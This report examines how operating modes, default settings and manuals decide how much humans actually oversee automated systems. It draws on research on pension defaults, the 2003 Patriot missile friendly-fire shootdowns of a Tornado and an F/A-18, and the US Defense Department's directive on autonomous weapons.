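# Default settings, operating modes and manuals: what decides how far people oversee automated systems

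## How modes, defaults and manuals decide who is in control

Lawmakers, armed forces and companies all ask for human oversight of automated systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. To do this, a person must be able to see what the system is about to do while there is still time to change it. Whether they can depends on how somebody has set up the system.

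The Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. "A human supervises it" is true of both modes, but that description leaves out what the system does when the operator does nothing. If a soldier looks away at the wrong moment, the system may launch a missile in automatic mode but will not in semi-automatic mode, even if the soldier's console, training and orders are the same.

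### Modes, defaults and bypasses

An operating mode determines which actions a system takes by itself and which need a person. Under approval control, the system acts only if a person says yes, while under veto control it acts unless a person stops it. People often call these arrangements "in the loop" and "on the loop", but those phrases are broader. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, uses "in the loop" for any arrangement in which people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" for one in which the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes when necessary. Approval and veto are easier to check, because a tester can leave a request unanswered and see whether the system acts.

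One system can give people different amounts of control over different actions. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little direction, might read documents freely but wait for a person's approval before deleting one. So we can say who is in control only for a given kind of action in a given mode.

A default is the setting in force when nobody has chosen one. It is usually the setting the product shipped with, but a reset, reinstallation or update can restore a default years later, after the people who changed it have left. A bypass is a setting or switch position that suspends a protective function or a request for approval. Many bypasses have a legitimate purpose, such as letting a technician test a sensor without shutting down the plant every time the reading jumps. They become a problem when someone leaves them on after the work is finished.

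### Policy, manual and configuration

An organisation can cite its policy, the manual or the machine's configuration to support a claim of human oversight, but the three can conflict.

The policy is a general requirement, and it can be very vague. Hawley writes that for roughly twenty years automated air and missile defence systems in the United States have had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the systems were built or run. Decision makers, developers and users confidently asserted that they met it, even where that meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Such a loose requirement allows approval control, veto control, or an operator who exercises no control at all.

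The manual is more specific. It lists the modes, explains how to enter and leave them, and may advise when to use each one. But it affects the machine only through people who have read it. Only the configuration, the settings and switch positions in force at a given moment, directly affects what the machine does. A policy can require approval while the configuration provides only a veto, and a manual can describe a confirmation step that a later software version dropped. These mismatches can arise without anyone lying, because different people wrote the policy, the manual and the settings at different times and for different readers.

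Several parties configure an automated system, and some have more control than others. The maker decides which modes exist, picks the defaults and usually writes the manual. The buyer orders a particular version and writes the policy staff must follow. An administrator, such as a control engineer in a plant or an IT department in an office, can often lock a setting on or off for everybody. The operator chooses among the remaining options, sometimes minute by minute. If the maker never built an approval mode, no policy can add one. Users can often change the fewest settings, yet Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on them, and that developers, deployers and users should share it.

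A system's modes can also be hidden from the buyer, the operator, the accident investigator or all three. If a mode appears in no manual, the buyer cannot write a rule about it. If a mode is in the manual but no lamp, label or line on the screen shows that it is active, the operator cannot see that it is on when making a decision. And if people can switch a mode on and off without leaving a record, an investigator has only their recollections to go on after an accident.

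### Mode error

A mode error occurs when a person takes an action that would be correct in one mode while the system is in another. Competent people can make this error too. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine, since it takes both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

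Much of what researchers know about how modes affect control comes from aviation. In 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. During the approach a pilot selected a lower altitude, which is routine. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had previously entered, the same input also put the automation into a descent mode that held the engines at idle and did not apply the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

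Sarter, in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dates the first reports of mode errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s, and names poor feedback from the automation and pilots' inadequate mental models of it among the main causes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, lists three problems: people misidentify the current mode, they know the mode but don't understand how the system behaves in it, or they can't predict its behaviour. A bright label on the screen would fix only the first problem. The other two call for training, or for fewer and simpler modes.

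The mode error that matters most for oversight is mistaking veto control for approval control. An operator who makes this mistake treats silence as safe, believing that the system will not act without approval, when in fact it will act unless someone objects. The opposite mistake usually does less harm because the action does not happen and somebody notices, although in air defence failing to fire can also be disastrous.

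### How firmly defaults stick

All this matters more because people do not routinely look through the settings and choose what suits them. The best-known evidence comes from the 401(k), a retirement savings account that American employers offer. Employees traditionally had to sign up for it. Under automatic enrolment, which is a form of veto control, the employer signs up every new employee and anyone who objects can opt out.

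Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after such a change and found significantly higher participation under automatic enrolment. According to Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, employees in that study were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default. A substantial fraction of the participants hired under automatic enrolment also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Someone who unpacks a machine with its confirmation step switched off may likewise take that setting as the maker's advice.

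Jachimowicz and colleagues then pooled 58 sets of data, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out arrangements with opt-in ones. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Where the choice was a plain yes or no, pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points, which is large by the standards of behavioural research. The results also varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two were negative and statistically significant. By the usual measure, 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise.

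To help explain the spread in effect sizes, two trained coders rated each study on whether its default looked like a recommendation, whether it looked like the status quo, and how much easier it was to accept than to change. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects. Surprisingly, ease made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that it hardly varied across the studies. Governments do change how easy it is to opt out. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

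Researchers dispute how far to trust averages of this kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice looks, meant to steer people without forcing them. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful results, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether there was any average effect. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis on the Replication Index, a researcher's blog, disputes the conclusion that many readers drew. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative results, which may not exist.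 The same models also still estimate a wide spread of real effects around that average. By the reanalysis's own method, about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated their figure, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably have a real and often large effect, but neither 0.68 nor 0.12 predicts what will happen with a particular switch on a particular machine.

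It is more useful to know when defaults fail. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied a further default in pension plans, automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution on set dates unless the employee declines. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%. It had mostly counted who opted out before the first increase was due, and so could not see what people did when the money actually moved. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see it, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. (Plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, showed a higher rate, around 60%.)

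The effect of the original default also faded as employees who had to sign up for themselves did so over time and closed much of the gap. After accounting for that, for job changes and for people who cashed out their accounts, Choi and colleagues found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income.

People are also more likely to keep a default when they have little time to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found this effect across four experiments and a pooled analysis, and the default had little or no advantage when people had more time. People are less inclined to keep a pre-selected option if they suspect the motives behind it.

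Nobody in the pension studies was supervising a machine, so their results should be applied to oversight with care, but they suggest that people will keep permissive defaults more readily than protective ones. A protective default, such as a warning chime in a car or a prompt that interrupts work, burdens the user every time it operates, much as automatic escalation does, so people will probably drop it. A permissive default doesn't burden the user until there is an accident, so people will probably keep it. An operator with seconds to decide will probably accept the default settings, whereas an administrator with a month to plan an installation has time to change them.

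### Settings, or the people who work with them

The view tested here is that a system's operating mode, default settings and manual determine whether a person ever gets to make a decision. The main competing view is that oversight depends on training, attention, time and incentives, and that a setting is only as effective as the person using it.

The rival view, that control depends on the people overseeing the system, also has strong support. After 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight of AI agents either, because users who must approve prompt after prompt develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the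 more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills decay, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. Gaube and colleagues list knowledge, motivation, available time and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight, but they also include the design of the overseer's display. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

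Hawley's evidence is mixed, however. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who watches a nearly autonomous system, because people are poor at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. If no realistic amount of training makes a person good at that job, whoever chose veto control has already decided most of the outcome.

A little arithmetic shows where the two views meet. Call the share of consequential actions for which the settings give a person a chance to decide or stop the coverage, and the share of dangerous actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer stops the detection rate. If coverage is the same for dangerous actions as for the rest, the share of dangerous actions that people stop is the product of the two:

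share stopped = coverage × detection rate

The number of dangerous actions people stop depends on coverage, which is the share of those actions that the settings send to a reviewer, and on the detection rate, which is the share of those sent that the reviewer stops. Suppose a system attempts 100 dangerous actions. If the settings send 90 to a reviewer who stops one in ten, people stop 9. If the settings send only 10 to a reviewer who stops nine in ten, people again stop 9. Coverage and detection also affect each other, because an administrator who raises coverage by requiring approval for everything may tire the reviewer and lower the detection rate. The research on defaults concerns only coverage. It suggests how long a setting will stay unchanged, but not whether anyone reads the prompts.

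The settings view would be supported by cases in which the same people got different results after a change of mode, a dangerous action went ahead before anybody had a chance to stop it, or well-trained crews made mode errors. Evidence for the rival view would include results that changed with training, workload or pay while the settings stayed the same, and users quickly switching off protective settings that makers had left on. The strongest evidence for the rival view would be cases in which a person saw the dangerous action, had time to refuse it and let it through.

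Bypasses are hard to classify because they fit both views. When a crew under pressure to keep production going disables a safety device and an accident follows, the pressure explains why they did it, and the bypass switch explains how they could and perhaps why nobody noticed. A fair way to judge whether the switch mattered is to imagine the same crew under the same pressure with a switch that springs back by itself or sounds an alarm in the control room. The setting mattered in its own right if that change would have prevented the accident, but not if the crew would have wedged the switch with a piece of wood.

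## Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Soldiers were at the consoles both times. The loss of the F/A-18 shows unusually clearly how a mode can change the meaning of an order. Published accounts still differ on which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado.

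### From detection to launch

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's part in the air battle from a van linked to a radar and several launchers. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and an officer there, the tactical director, can give them orders.

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the software uses its flight path and other characteristics to assign it to a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars). The crew then add information from other sources, such as identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They also apply the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire.

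A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator approves the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. In both modes the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. If the crew is slow to act, an enemy missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, and a friendly pilot may die in automatic mode.

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is mostly all or nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", meaning places where an operator can influence the computer's logic during an engagement. A crew that wants the computer's speed against ballistic missiles has to accept most of its other decisions.

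### Where automatic mode came from

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable because no friendly aircraft could fly that high and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated very high risks. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify.

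Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred mode. Hawley worked on studies of the system before it entered service in January 1984, and these suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The algorithms were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army's first guidance therefore told units not to use automatic mode. But the mode stayed in the machine, because the Safeguard logic was available and might help in some Cold War emergency. Only an instruction kept crews from using it, and the Army could reverse that instruction without changing any equipment.

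Iraq fired Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot a limited ability to hit such short-range ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and Hawley recalls an Army "very full of itself" after the war. The Army went on using automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training.

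The success behind this change of mind was in doubt. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) cite MIT professor Theodore Postol's view that the 1991 interception rate may have been as low as zero. In that war a Patriot battery also failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long without restarting it.

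In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode. He argued the point with the people developing the system and its training, but did not persuade them. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the two shootdowns proved him right. He also led the Army Research Laboratory's review of them, so he knows the case better than almost anyone else who has written about it publicly.

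By 2003, Patriot crews normally used automatic mode against ballistic missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews in both Gulf wars engaged these missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the main public account and summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, while a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. A Patriot missile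 hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

The British summary does not name the battery's engagement mode. It says the crew launched the missile after having "about one minute to decide whether to engage", which suggests that the soldiers made the decision. US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, likewise concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the crew acted on the computer's recommendation, which sounds like semi-automatic mode.

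Other accounts suggest the batteries were in automatic mode. Breaking Defense (2017), which draws on Hawley's work, reported that Patriot batteries fired automatically at the time unless a person overrode them. Hawley, in Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots*, attributes both shootdowns to a system "used in automatic mode". The MIT slides, from May 2004, describe the shootdowns only as "believed to be in this mode".

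The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. The RAF board used it to describe a battery cut off from its headquarters. FlightGlobal reported that missing communications equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for the automatic engagement mode. An Army briefing on the lessons of the war said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) took this as advice to operate the system manually, though the Army may have meant that batteries should not fight alone.

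The accounts also differ on decision time. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the Tornado, while the RAF board gives one minute. They may be counting from different moments. The battery may also have had different settings for different threats. Hawley describes units in 2003 as in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could leave ballistic missiles to the computer and still have to approve a shot at anything else. Separate settings would reconcile most of the accounts, but none of them confirms this explanation.

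The disagreement remains, and the American boards' reports are classified. Both accounts rest on evidence, since the RAF board had witness statements from both countries and Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries.

The crew might have acted the same way in either mode, since the display showed a missile coming at them and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If so, the mode would matter less. But the RAF board also found that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay would therefore probably have saved the aircraft in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it would have let the launch go ahead.

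In a third incident, on 25 March, Government Executive reported that a crew had left its battery in automatic mode while taking cover, and that the radar wrongly identified an American F-16 as hostile. The F-16's pilot fired first and hit the battery's radar site with a missile, hurting nobody. Automatic mode is supposed to give people a veto, but this crew had no chance to use it because nobody was at the console.

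### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. Hawley writes that they had batteries switch their launchers to standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, commanders had improvised a form of approval control, in which a person approved firing by changing a launcher's status.

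Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake about the same aircraft and concluded that it was itself the target. The soldiers grew more confident with each report, but the reports were not independent. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles, so adding a second radar could cause the kind of error it appeared to rule out.

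The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know that or forgot it under pressure.

This was a mode error, with veto control mistaken for approval control. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. The standby arrangement also tied human approval to a launcher's status rather than to a particular target, so someone could release a shot without being asked whether the track was really a missile.

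Other accounts largely support Hawley's. The Washington Post paraphrased the official summary as saying that the command post ordered a launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary directly as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status". Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent part of the war with the battalion, reports from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that an officer at the command post ordered the launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles. The crew could have opened a page of data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could look.

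The pilot would quite possibly have lived if the battery had been in semi-automatic mode, though the crew might have approved the shot a few seconds later, since everyone believed that the missile was real. The best evidence comes from another battery in the same battalion, about 100 miles to the south. Its display also began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and that battery too had orders to launch, according to Riggs. Its officers had more time because they were further from the front, and they used it to examine the flight data. They caught the mistake and held fire.

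Some evidence also supports the rival view that control depends more on people than on settings. The day after the F/A-18 was shot down, the display of the battery responsible showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was authorised to fire on its own. Its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The crew's beliefs had changed overnight, though no source reports a change of mode.

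The finer points can't be settled from recordings because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Soldiers had complained for some time that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

An Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch, and recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand for not doing so. Hawley attributed the board's view to hindsight and considered the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the recommendation may not have been followed.

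### Two engagements out of eleven

US units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. *Machine Failing* puts the figure at three in twelve, or 25%, but that count includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

The shootdown rate is far lower when measured against coalition sorties. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same weeks, so two shootdowns amount to one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. The 18% share is also correct, but it is much higher because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by roughly 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

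If *p* is the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a Patriot engagement, *F* the number of friendly sorties and *E* the number of enemy missiles engaged, then the expected number of mistaken engagements is *pF*, and

share of engagements against friends ≈ *pF* ÷ (*pF* + *E*)

With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, the share changes with the error rate as follows:

| Chance of engaging a friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft engaged, on average | Share of all engagements |
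|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

To keep mistakes below 1% of engagements, the error rate would have had to be about one in 450,000. In a massed attack of 1,000 missiles with only 100 friendly sorties in the air, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would lead on average to the loss of 0.1 friendly aircraft, against 1,000 justified engagements. Running the same software in automatic mode could therefore be sensible in that war and reckless in Iraq. The Board made much the same point, describing the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but a poor match for the conditions of 2003.

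Sorties are only a rough measure of exposure, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot, while several batteries could track the same aircraft at once. The Board thought there could have been millions of occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could cause losses. The figure of one in 20,500 also doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, most of which led to no launch, sometimes because a person intervened. Before the invasion, Riggs's team watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

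Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles did damage. Crews let six more go because they were not going to land anywhere important, a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Some of the Iraqi missiles took only three or four minutes from launch to impact, according to the MIT slides. Requiring approval for every shot might have saved the F/A-18, but it would have put some of the interceptions at risk.

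### What failed besides the mode

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and the engagement mode was not among them. IFF failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

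Poor communications left the crew with little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the theatre. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share their tracks or identify which ones were the same object, and a battery could be "very much alone". Planners of the aircraft's return routes had not taken enough account of where the Patriots were.

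The crews' training made them unlikely to question the display. According to Hawley, Patriot units had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board criticised the reliance on rote drills and concluded that Patriot was too lethal to leave to crews trained to such a limited standard. According to the Army briefing in Government Executive, officers had also focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

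Much of this was known before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified objects, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and the Army acknowledged in an internal report that nobody passed the warning to Patriot units in Kuwait. Riggs reports that Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

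Two of these failures look more like bad settings than bad equipment. Somebody should have loaded the Mode 1 codes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad because Patriot's developers had based them on the many types available around the world. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. In effect, they were a factory default that nobody had adapted to this war. The mode determined whether the crew had to say yes or no, but the criteria had already put a missile symbol in front of them.

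*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. Developers fixed the requirements at the start and heard from soldiers only in the final tests, when changing the design was too slow and expensive. The article casts doubt on whether more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the identification problems left them so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. That counts against the training explanation, although officers in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 case did check their data and hold fire. Hawley's 2007 review makes the related criticism that the Army assumed operators would make up for known classification errors and never tested whether they could.

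### What the Army changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team recommended rethinking Patriot's automation so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire, and developing much more expert crews. In Hawley's view, a crew that accepts the computer's recommendation without question is not in effective control, even if it presses the button itself.

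The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It called for more operator control over a battery's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4, better information sharing between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In unclassified extracts from its full report, the board recommends a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy instead of a fully automated one, and training exercises with surprises that the crew hasn't been briefed on.

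The most drastic change came during the war, after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never really tested. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

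The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) announced satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to identify and match objects more accurately. The Army also tested a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, which was meant to take over the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the van if it proved fast enough.

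The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, Weapon Safe prevents automatic launches, but it also requires operators to explicitly consent to engaging a track. Operators now approve the target instead of the launcher, so an order to ready the launchers should no longer be enough to fire a missile. Hawley calls this a step back from fully automated engagement. The article does not say whether Weapon Safe is on when a battery starts up or who may turn it off.

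Training changed less than the equipment. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School showed that crews could learn through deliberate practice on difficult cases instead of drills. Units then gained access to more simulators, but the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part, received little follow-up. The Army's personnel system also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they could become expert. By 2017 trainees were learning how to query the system's classifications and practising on incidents like those of 2003, though their courses were not substantially longer. Hawley wrote that year that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had never seen before.

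## Weapons with both supervised and automatic modes: what the rules count

Weapon Safe changed a single weapon, but the United States also has a general rule for weapons that can fire without a person's approval. This is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense order. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The version discussed here, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

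The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although many people think it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the revision that the phrase had never appeared in department policy. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). On its own, the standard would give an inspector little more to check than the "positive human control" that Hawley complained about, but the rest of the directive is more precise.

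### How the directive classifies weapons

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

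In this report's terms, operator-supervised weapons are under veto control. Semi-autonomous weapons are only roughly under approval control, because they may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot. Patriot would count as semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and as operator-supervised in automatic mode. Under American policy, a weapon that fires unless someone stops it is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier is supervising it attentively.

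Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, the directive does not make clear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

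Sometimes a weapon's classification depends on its manual. "Fire and forget" missiles, which find their target with their own seeker after launch, count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded area without those procedures, the missile would in effect select the target.

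### Which weapons need senior review

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group of three officials must approve it again before it enters service. The requirement expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so one autonomous mode is enough to require review, even if crews are expected to leave it off.

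Several uses are exempt from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it targets equipment and defends a crewed vehicle, a crewed ship or a base with people in it against sudden or massed attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

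Patriot's automatic mode, used to protect a base from ballistic missiles, closely fits the base-defence exemption. An aircraft is materiel even with a crew inside, so limiting the exemption to materiel targets would not have protected the three airmen killed in 2003.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement, and officials must document why each one is exempt. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, a national security law publication.

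| Case | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every target and the weapon has no autonomous mode | No |
| The same weapon also has a mode in which it selects targets | Yes, unless its intended use is exempt |
| A supervised automatic mode defends a crewed ship against a massed missile attack | No |
| An update gives an existing weapon its first autonomous mode | Yes, unless its intended use is exempt |
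| An update changes the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon | Only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval |

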